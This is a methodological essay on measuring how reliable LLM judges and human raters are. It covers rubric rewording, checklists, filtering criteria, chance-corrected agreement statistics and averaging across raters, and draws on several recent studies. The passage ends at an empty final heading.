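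The judge can score all the criteria in one reply or each criterion in a separate call. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based judging, uses separate calls to reduce halo effects. Changing such details takes minutes, and rerunning the judge is cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, paid less than $240 for about 130,000 verdicts. A team can therefore easily keep editing the prompt until some agreement figure looks good.

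### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Someone who reports that a new prompt made a judge "more consistent" may mean that the judge repeats its own scores more often, that different judges give more similar scores, or that the judge's scores are closer to people's. A prompt can improve one of these without improving the others.

A test that Han and Kim ran before their main study included an invented conversation in which a user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure for collecting visit summaries, and asks where to go. The reply asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting. Under one criterion in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, any reply that asks for more context should fail, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed this one. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply broke the rule,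 but its verdict was "true", apparently because the criterion was phrased negatively.

The three-part model needs a fourth part to describe this, because a judge has quirks that recur whenever it scores the same output, and its scores also vary from run to run. Suppose the construct accounts for 0.45 of the variance in scores, bias shared by all judges for 0.20, each judge's own quirks for 0.25, and variation between runs for 0.10. A judge's scores then correlate at 0.90 with its own scores on a second run, at 0.65 with another judge's scores, and at $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67, with the construct.

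Suppose someone rewrites an ambiguous instruction in a way that gives all the judges the same wrong reading, so that half of the quirk variance becomes shared bias. The correlation between judges rises from 0.65 to 0.775, while a single judge's correlations with itself and with the construct stay the same. But the average of five judges correlates less with the construct, falling from 0.79 to 0.74, because the judges now share some mistakes that used to differ and partly cancel out.

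Agreement with people is usually the best evidence of the three because it uses information from outside the judges. It still doesn't establish validity, since a judge can share people's biases. Self-agreement is the weakest evidence, since the judges with position bias were also stable.

### Rewriting the clauses on which judges split

When judges disagree about a clause in a rubric, the clause may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether a team could use these disagreements to repair a rubric without collecting any human ratings. Their panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure went as follows:

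1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split the rubrics into short clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, which stayed as they were. This made 75 clauses across three datasets.
2. The five judges marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable on a fifth of the data, with brief reasons.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed. If three judges pass an output and two fail it, for example, six of the ten pairs disagree.
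4. For each quality in the rubric, they selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five and never more than half.
5. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing outputs that had split the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
6. As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest, following the same rules.
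7. The judges scored the remaining four-fifths of the data with each version of the rubric.

The researchers compared the scores with people's only after this. They had decided beforehand to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha between judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. SummEval has news summaries rated by experts, HealthBench has physicians' verdicts on whether replies meet a criterion, and USR has ratings of replies in conversations.

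| Change after rewriting the contested clauses | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Agreement between judges, compared with rewriting random clauses | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

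The last row shows rank correlations for SummEval and USR, and a measure of classification accuracy for HealthBench. The drop on HealthBench isn't statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. On USR, agreement between judges rose by 0.027, with an interval that excluded zero, but this was below the 0.05 threshold. On HealthBench, there was no detectable change in agreement between judges, but the test was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items. Alpha on those items would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05.

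#### What the control establishes

Disagreement between judges identified clauses whose wording affected consensus. Rewriting random clauses instead left alpha on SummEval at 0.572, compared with 0.577 for the original rubric, so editing alone doesn't explain the gain. The added examples probably don't explain it either, since across the three datasets 16 of the 23 random clauses received examples, compared with only 12 of the 23 contested ones.

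The control can't show that the new wording was right. Contested clauses also started with more disagreement to remove. Testing whether the missing human input mattered would have required another version, in which the editor rewrote the same contested clauses after seeing human ratings of some of the outputs.

Given an invented clause such as "The summary contains only important information," judges might split over whether a quotation from a bystander is important. An editor that sees only the judges' reasons can rule quotations out, and all five judges will then apply that rule, even though the experts may have valued a good quotation. Han and Kim make the more general point that the procedure has no information about which reading the human annotators held.

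#### What the null result leaves open

Han and Kim warn that they ran no equivalence tests, so failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. Any change may also have been small, because their figure for agreement with experts uses the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging had already removed much of the noise.

The three-part model can roughly predict the effect of the edits if alpha stands in for the reliability of one judge. The correlation with the experts should have risen from 0.501 to about 0.509 if the edits removed only noise, or fallen to about 0.481 if they turned noise into shared bias. The observed value was 0.494, with an interval wide enough to include both predictions. The results make a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely, but they don't show whether the edits slightly helped or slightly harmed the panel.

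A few other results suggest that rewriting the contested clauses may do harm. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after rewriting these clauses than after rewriting random ones, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. The intervals for all three differences include zero, though the SummEval interval only barely does.

The edit also made one judge less consistent between runs and another more consistent. When Han and Kim reran the judges on a sample of the summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a different score in 8.6% of comparisons between runs with the original rubric and in 11.3% with the edited one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figure fell from 10.2% to 5.1%. Measuring only agreement between judges would not have revealed that Claude Opus 5.5 had become less consistent.

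### Judges that write their own rubrics

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that model judges often agree because they all reward surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72 on average.

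For answers from two of the 32 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the researchers also had each judge recall relevant knowledge, list its likely biases and write its own rubric before scoring. Scores from different judges then correlated at only 0.224 for DeepSeek-R1's answers and 0.254 for Qwen3-235B's. When all the judges used the same five dimension names (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under each, the correlations rose to 0.543 and 0.702.

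Sharing the names raised average agreement from about 0.24 to 0.62. The paper's claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of total agreement is based on this increase of 0.38, which is about 62% of 0.62. Sharing a complete rubric added almost nothing. Between Gemini and GPT, the only pair with figures for both versions, the correlation rose from 0.588 to 0.606 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and fell from 0.680 to 0.649 on Qwen3-235B's.

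Much of the agreement between judges disappears when they choose their own rubrics, and Song and colleagues conclude that shared rubrics create an illusion of consensus. A simpler explanation is that judges with different rubrics were measuring different things. If one judge scores a Gothic horror story for dread and another for psychological ambiguity, there is no reason to expect their scores to match. Part of a protocol's purpose is to specify what judges measure, and shared dimension names do this. The experiment does show that agreement under a common rubric is weak evidence that the rubric suits the task, because much of that agreement depends on the rubric being shared.

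#### Does lower agreement mean better evaluation?

In a broader comparison with the ordinary rubric, adding the knowledge and reflection steps lowered the correlation between judges from 0.643 to 0.426 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 for Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of deeper evaluation, with the judges no longer relying on shared shortcuts and starting to disagree about substance.

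The best example is an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China, which had banned for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren in 2021. Under the ordinary rubric, Gemini still gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. After the knowledge step, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Agreement between the judges fell, but two of the scores became more sensible.

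The researchers chose this case from those with the largest disagreements, however, so it can't show what usually happened. The overall fall in agreement has at least two possible explanations. In the three-part model, agreement between judges is the sum of the construct's share and the shared bias, so an agreement of 0.64 might consist of 0.40 construct and 0.24 bias. If agreement falls to 0.43, the bias might have dropped to 0.03 or the construct's share to 0.19, with the other part unchanged. With the scores of three judges averaged, the correlation with the construct would start at 0.73, then rise to 0.80 if the bias had dropped or fall to 0.55 if the construct's share had dropped.

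Song and colleagues try to exclude the second explanation by comparing subjects. Agreement rose by 0.22 for education tasks and 0.27 for academic ones, but fell by 0.06 for literature. They argue that noise alone would have lowered agreement everywhere. But noise from writing rubrics could vary by task, since judges can all follow the same well-known conventions for an academic abstract but have fewer to follow for a sales pitch. Disagreements of taste also seem too small to explain the overall result, since agreement across all tasks fell by 0.178 at the same temperature setting.

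Song and colleagues treat higher agreement in education as a sign that knowledge anchored the judges, and lower agreement in literature as a sign that knowledge revealed real differences, so no change in agreement could count against their method. Closer agreement and better judgment can go together, as in one of their examples. After the knowledge step, all three judges noticed that the overseas sales figures in a financial report were invented, and they gave the report 4.53, 4.60 and 4.68.

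Song and colleagues also trained two small reward models, which learn to predict a judge's preferences. Training against the one based on the knowledge step kept improving quality until step 1,200, compared with step 400 for the other. This result is more relevant than agreement, but it is preliminary and comes from a single model. The study has no human ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which way of judging is more accurate.

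### Edits that brought judges closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, 2026) took existing human ratings and changed only the judge's prompt. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate student essays and how well model outputs followed instructions, and measured agreement with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

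When GPT-4o scored all the criteria for one set of essays in one reply, its word choice scores had a tau of 0.439 with human scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call raised this to 0.452, and adding background information and three essays with their human scores raised it to 0.554. The full set of changes improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion, but sometimes only slightly. For content on another set of essays, tau rose from 0.696 to 0.698. The effects on Llama were less predictable. On word choice, separate calls raised its tau from 0.527 to 0.547, but adding the background and examples lowered it to 0.507.

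Separate calls made the biggest difference on the instruction-following task, where the judges answered a list of yes/no questions about each output. GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one reply, where it tended to say yes to everything, and 0.464 when it answered them separately. But breaking a judgment into parts doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people, since one overall score had a higher tau of 0.536. This comparison isn't exact, because people had also used a different format for each.

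Essays with human scores show the judge the standards people use to score. The examples in Han and Kim's procedure are outputs that five judges already agree on, so they only reflect the judges' own standards.

#### CheckEval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favorable evidence for checklists. People first divide a quality such as fluency into narrower parts and write yes/no questions about each, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. A language model then adds questions and removes unsuitable ones. The judge answers about 25 questions per quality, and the score is the share of yes answers.

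Using 12 judges, the researchers compared this method with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for a single score for each quality. They report that agreement between judges improved by an average of 0.45, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure. For all 12 judges together, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. Fleiss' kappa rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat.

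Yes/no answers are easier to agree on than scores from 1 to 5, so the researchers also converted G-Eval's scores to two categories. This raised its kappa on SummEval from 0.19 to 0.28, closing about a third of the gap with CheckEval. The comparison still isn't quite even, because the CheckEval figure seems to measure agreement on single questions, while the G-Eval figure measures agreement on a whole quality.

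Unlike Han and Kim's edits, the checklists also brought the judges' ratings closer to human ratings. The average rank correlation between the two rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.43 to 0.56 on Topical-Chat. Much of the gain came from judges that had done badly before. On SummEval, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45 for Mistral-Small and from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was already one of the best.

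This may explain why the two studies got different results. With the G-Eval prompts on SummEval, Han and Kim's five newer judges had an alpha of 0.541, compared with 0.09 for CheckEval's 12 older ones. The samples and details of the calculation differ, but there was probably much less noise to remove from the newer judges' scores. CheckEval also relied on people to define the parts of each quality. When Lee and colleagues left this to a language model, it often mixed up qualities, such as coherence and fluency.

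A checklist can still measure something slightly different from the original rating. Three people applied the checklists to 20 summaries, and their scores correlated 0.69 with the experts' earlier ratings. Some of the difference is noise, but some may come from criteria like fluency, where the experts seem to have cared more about readability than about the strict grammar emphasized in the written definition.

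#### Dropping the criteria that judges can't agree on

Instead of rewriting contested criteria, evaluators can remove them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply each criterion by

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + \text{outputs on which all judges agree}}{2 + \text{outputs judged}} .$$

If the judges agree on 18 of 20 outputs for a criterion, it scores 19/22, or 0.86. If they agree on only 14, it scores 15/22, or 0.68, and is dropped under a cutoff of 0.80.

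On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, this filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The filter chose criteria without using human labels, so agreement between judges carried some information about agreement with people. But the new kappa covers only the criteria that remained. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree can raise agreement, but the evaluation may no longer test qualities such as how well a response builds an argument.

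The filter removed more than half of the criteria in two groups of financial tasks, keeping 286 of 624 and 81 of 195. Agreement on those tasks rose to about 0.97, but this was agreement with labels from language models, not people. On the legal tasks, a criterion's $\hat q$ correlated only weakly with its agreement with human labels (0.127). The judges also gave "yes" labels more often than people did, between 55.6% and 62.9% of the time compared with 47.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this mismatch, as one would expect of a bias that the judges share. Testing whether the filtered rubric is better overall would require comparing its total scores with experts' judgments of the complete documents.

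### How a checklist changes the standard

Some checklists pass an output only if it passes every check. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and the errors are independent. A good output then passes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the checklist rejects about 40% of good outputs even though each check seems reasonable on its own.

| Number of checks | Good outputs that pass if every answer must be yes | Good outputs that pass if one "no" is allowed |
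| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |

The ten-check example comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's datasets, multiplying the checks' pass rates predicted the actual pass rate to within two percentage points. CheckEval avoids the problem because it averages the answers, so the same ten checks would lower a good output's average score by only 0.05. The problem can return if the evaluators then require a score of, say, 0.95.

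Asgari and colleagues also tested checklists on answers that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Without a checklist, the judge passed 81% of the faithful answers and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it caught 95% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. The most damaging check forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed this check, because answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

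Judges can agree closely while applying a bad standard. In another test, judges graded reports on security problems in simulated computer systems. Using hand-written checks, each of three Claude judges passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. Using checks written by a language model, each passed between 0% and 4.2%. The generated checks included requirements that were not in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Replacing the judge would not have fixed this, and high agreement between the judges would have made the results look trustworthy.

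Asking a language model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities is common, but it can make the rubric worse. When Asgari and colleagues did this with the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, because the reviewing model added its own requirements. When the model reviewed a rubric derived from human labels, it deleted a check for missing risks because the check was "vague". That rubric had caught every report that left out a risk its author hadn't anticipated, but after the review it caught between 8% and 25% of them.

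### Rewording a prompt without changing its criteria

Paraphrasing the criteria may change the scores even when the evaluator means to keep the criteria the same, though the average effect is often small. In Han and Kim's study, the editor also rewrote each complete rubric once, with instructions not to add anything new. Alpha between judges changed by −0.007 on SummEval, +0.015 on HealthBench and −0.012 on USR, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three.

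Asgari and colleagues presented the same security checks as a list, as a paragraph and as a set of scores from 1 to 5. The hand-written checks passed 95.8%, 97.9% and 95.8% of correct reports, respectively, and the generated ones passed 4.2%, 4.2% and 8.3%. The content of the checks mattered far more than their format. On the faithful answers, though, turning the ten checks into a paragraph raised the share that passed from 41% to 75%. The criteria were worded the same, but the new format changed the rule for combining them, so the judge no longer had to fail an answer because of one doubtful inference.

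Asgari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which edits that preserved the criteria and passed the usual validation checks still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the domains where it was to be used. Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that formatting details such as separators and spacing can change a language model's accuracy, and that a format that helps one model may not help another.

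These results are compatible, because an average can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. If a paraphrase makes a judge pass ten outputs that it used to fail and fail ten that it used to pass, the pass rate stays the same. Evaluators therefore need to count changed verdicts and compare that count with how many change when they rerun the old prompt. GPT-6 Luna gave different scores in 24.6% of comparisons between runs of the same SummEval prompt, so if a quarter of its scores changed after a paraphrase, the new wording might have had no effect.

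When a prompt's wording affects the judge's scores, evaluators can average the scores from several paraphrases, which partly cancels the effect of any one wording. Averaging does not correct for a mistaken criterion that all the paraphrases share.

### When a prompt edit is likely to help

The most promising edits give the judge new information about the construct, such as examples that people have scored or background that the human raters saw but the judge didn't. An edit that only settles a disagreement between judges is riskier. A team can still use such disagreements to find unclear clauses, as Han and Kim recommend, but should use human labels or the original instructions to decide which reading is right. In the example of the bystander's quotation, the team would have to find out whether the experts considered quotations important.

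The gain from editing the prompt also depends on how the team uses the scores. If the team already averages five judges, an edit that reduces noise will add little, and an edit that leads all five to misapply a criterion in the same way can do more harm than the original ambiguity. If a judge's scores vary mainly between runs on the same item, averaging several runs may be enough, without changing the criteria.

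Splitting a judgment into yes/no questions is worth trying with a weak judge, or when developers need to know what went wrong. People should write or check the questions. Before using the questions to pass or fail outputs, developers should run them on outputs that people consider good and count how many each question rejects. They can also plant faults in some outputs to see whether the judge's answers change. They should report separately how many good outputs pass and how many bad ones fail, because a checklist that rejects almost everything will look accurate on a test set of mostly bad outputs. One such rubric in Asgari and colleagues' study would have been 89% accurate on a set in which nine in ten outputs were flawed, and 52% accurate on a balanced one.

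Every edit needs a test on human-rated outputs that the team hasn't used in the prompt or while revising it. Only the verdicts that change can show whether the new prompt is better. Suppose an edit changes 20 verdicts out of 100, with 13 now matching the human label and 7 no longer matching it. Agreement with the human labels rises by six percentage points, but an edit that made no real difference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

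## Measuring reliability without being misled by it

Teams usually calculate agreement to decide whether new instructions or a new judge prompt worked, but overall agreement can be high even when annotators often disagree about a rare label. Suppose two people label 100 chatbot outputs as safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" for 90 outputs and "unsafe" for 2. Each also calls 4 outputs unsafe that the other calls safe. They agree on 92% of the outputs, but when one says "unsafe", the other agrees only a third of the time.

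### Correcting for chance

Two raters who rarely say "unsafe" will agree often even if they pick the unsafe outputs at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Each rater here says "safe" 94% of the time and "unsafe" 6% of the time. By chance, both would say "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of outputs and "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so $p_e$ is 0.8872 and

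$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.8872}{1 - 0.8872} = \frac{0.0328}{0.1128} = 0.29 .$$

The raters achieved 29% of the possible improvement over chance.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label is rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement, because skewed labels can lower kappa even when judges usually match. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which for two labels estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of one label. In the example, this makes chance agreement only 0.11 and AC1 0.91.

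The same labels can therefore give 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the coefficient, and a team that calculates both coefficients can publish whichever it prefers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* avoids this by reporting both, as decided before the study. Its second round had a kappa of 0.306 and an AC1 of 0.595.

If the raters' job is to find unsafe outputs, the low kappa is the better warning. The kappa matters less if the evaluators only want to know what share of outputs is unsafe, since both raters put that share at 6%.

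### Matching the statistic to the data

The table draws on the overview in *Counting on Consensus*.

| Statistic | Suitable ratings | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | Labels | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two raters | Unstable when one label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels from three or more raters | Needs the same number of ratings for every item |
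| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores from any number of raters, even with some missing | Depends on how evaluators measure the distance between two ratings |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores | Comes in versions that can give very different results |

The weighted version of Cohen's kappa, used for ordered scales, counts near misses as partial agreement. To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, evaluators divide the disagreement in the ratings by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtract the result from 1. For numerical scores, they often measure disagreement by the squared difference, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

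The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. Evaluators have to choose whether differences in strictness between raters count as error (absolute agreement) or not (consistency), and whether they want the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores.

Suppose one rater gives three replies scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a more lenient rater gives them 2, 3 and 4.

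| Statistic | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.55 |
| ICC for one rater, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| ICC for one rater, consistency | 1.00 |

All five results are correct. The consistency ICC is suitable if both raters score every reply and the evaluators only need a ranking. If replies need a 3 to pass, the raters disagree about whether the second reply passes, so the evaluators need a statistic that counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

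*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.443 and an ICC of 0.888 for the same expert reviews, and calls the ICC excellent. It attributes the gap to differences in reviewers' strictness, which lower alpha but not this version of the ICC. Part of the gap also comes from averaging, because the ICC describes the average of all the reviewers while alpha describes individual ratings.

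### How agreement can rise without better judgment

For *CTISum* (2024), a dataset of cybersecurity reports, five experts rated 50 summaries from 1 to 5, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37. Merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 in the same ratings raised kappa to 0.61. The published counts imply that raw agreement rose from about 60% to 84%. Most of the ratings were 4s and 5s, so merging them hid disagreements about whether a summary was good or very good. The merged scale may be fine for deciding which summaries are acceptable, but its higher kappa is not evidence that the experts could tell two good systems apart.

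Rules for ties can have an even larger effect. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two model judges agreed on 30.5% of the verdicts in one comparison. Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict raised the figure to 86.5%, but under this rule a judge that always answered "tie" would score 100%.

Evaluators can also raise agreement by dropping difficult items. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes, or 85% when ties were excluded. Excluding ties also raised agreement between the experts from 63% to 81%. Part of the increase is due to chance, since random agreement is 33% with three options and 50% with two. But GPT-4's agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70 after correcting for chance. Excluding ties removed 36% of the votes, probably including many of the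 closest calls. The agreement of over 80% cited in the paper's conclusion covers only the remaining votes.

The mix of items also affects kappa. Suppose two raters each label 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe outputs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of outputs whatever the mix. If half of the outputs are unsafe, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are unsafe, it is 0.25. A team could more than double its kappa by adding unsafe outputs to the sample. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in four of the studies it replicated, each with fewer than 14% positive labels, raw agreement above 85%, and alpha below 0.45.

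Finally, agreement rises when raters see each other's answers. The three experts who scored summaries for *SummEval* (2020) had an alpha of 0.41 after the first round. They then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, with the other experts' scores visible, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the changes probably corrected mistakes, but *SummEval* acknowledges that the procedure could pull scores toward the first-round average. The 0.41 is a better estimate of how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone. It is also fairer to compare with the crowdworkers' 0.49, because the crowdworkers had only one round.

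### Conventional cut-offs

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) describes an alpha of 0.70 as moderate. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, on which 0.70 would be substantial. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) uses cut-offs of 0.667 for acceptable agreement and 0.800 for high agreement, so an alpha of 0.65 would be below acceptable there but still substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

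Landis and Koch themselves called their cut-offs for kappa arbitrary. Kappa depends on the mix of items, so under fixed cut-offs, two raters who are each right 90% of the time could have substantial agreement on one sample and only fair agreement on another. How high kappa needs to be also depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 may be plenty for comparing two chatbots on thousands of outputs, each rated by several people, but 0.8 may be too low if one person's label decides whether a chatbot can give out dosage advice.

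### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters with firm opposing views can each give the same ratings every time and still never agree with each other, so measuring a rater's consistency over time requires asking the same person to rate the same items again.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often annotators repeat their own labels. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four tasks, such as identifying offensive language, and labeled the same items again two weeks later. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent worker did so 81.5% of the time. Agreement between different workers was only slightly lower, at 66.7%. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so workers might be more consistent on ordinary items. But an earlier hate speech study by some of the same researchers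 found nearly the same rate of self-agreement, 74.5%.

A retest can show that a rater's answers are unstable, but it is weaker evidence about why. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that retests would separate subjective items, on which people differ but remain consistent, from ambiguous ones, on which they also contradict themselves. Their experiment didn't support this. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories didn't explain the workers' agreement or consistency. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, and their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

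The time between ratings affects how consistent raters appear. The same paper reviewed 56 publications that reported retests. Most of those that gave an interval repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their answers. Two compared different intervals, and both found less consistency after longer ones.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to a question they had asked in the past. Only one reply used personal information about them. Ten of these people repeated some of the comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. We would expect this rate if each answer independently had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

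When judgments were repeated, strong preferences kept their direction 73.9% of the time and slight ones 58.6%, though with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance. Because of this difference, the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. The model's reported accuracy of 72.8% therefore doesn't cover slight preferences.

Rerunning a model judge is a narrower test than asking a person to rate the same responses again weeks later, because only randomness in the model's output can change its scores. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, scored 300 responses three times with LLaMA-3-8B. The judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters.

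### Averaging several raters

Evaluators who average several raters need the reliability of the average, which the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the reliability of one rater, $R_1$:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1} .$$

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a single-rater reliability of 0.493 when SummEval's crowdworkers scored coherence. For the average of five workers, the formula gives

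$$R_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.493}{1 + 4 \times 0.493} = \frac{2.465}{2.972} = 0.829 .$$

If another five workers from the same pool scored the summaries, their average should correlate at about 0.83 with the first group's average. A reliability of 0.90 would take ten workers.

The formula applies to correlations and the ICC, not to percentage agreement. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) notes that kappa with squared-difference weights is equivalent to the ICC, so the formula probably works for that version of kappa too.

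One group of annotators can look more reliable than another just because it is larger. In SummEval, the average of three experts had a reliability of 0.792 for coherence, lower than the 0.829 for the average of five crowdworkers. But a single expert was more reliable than a single crowdworker (0.559 against 0.493), and the average of three crowdworkers would reach only 0.745. This comparison still somewhat favors the experts, because they had seen each other's scores.

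The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning equally reliable and equally correlated with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five model judges from different families and treats the result as an upper bound, since the assumption holds only roughly. A bigger mistake is to treat repeated runs of one judge as different judges, because averaging them reduces the variation between runs but not the consistent differences between that judge and others. In the earlier invented example, scores correlated 0.90 between runs of one judge and 0.65 between judges. The formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the average of five runs, but that average would correlate only 0.71 with another judge's five-run average.

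Averaging also leaves any bias that the raters share, so two panels can each be reliable and still disagree with each other.

### What kappa adds for 21 model judges

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with reference labels on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in total. On MT-Bench, the judges matched human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap ranged from about 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute this gap to chance agreement and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

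On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with people on 85% of pairs when ties are left out, but its kappa is only 0.511. Chance alone can't explain a gap that large. MT-Bench has three possible labels, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, so a judge that agreed with people on 85% of all pairs would have a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Gemini's kappa implies agreement on about 67% of all pairs. The original MT-Bench study reported similar figures for GPT-4, 66% with ties and 85% without. About half of Gemini's gap therefore seems to come from leaving out ties, which are difficult items, and half from chance. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but kappa and raw agreement should cover the same items.

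A judge's kappa also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.465, but 20th on JudgeBench, with 0.283. JudgeBench tests whether judges can identify correct answers. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but Llama's kappa on MT-Bench has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. About a dozen other judges fall within that margin, so some of the difference in rank may be due to chance.

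Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had retest reliability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10, so evaluators should also swap the order of the answers. Reversing the order changed Qwen's verdict for 18.9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing every pair in both orders and running the judge at least three times.

### What to report

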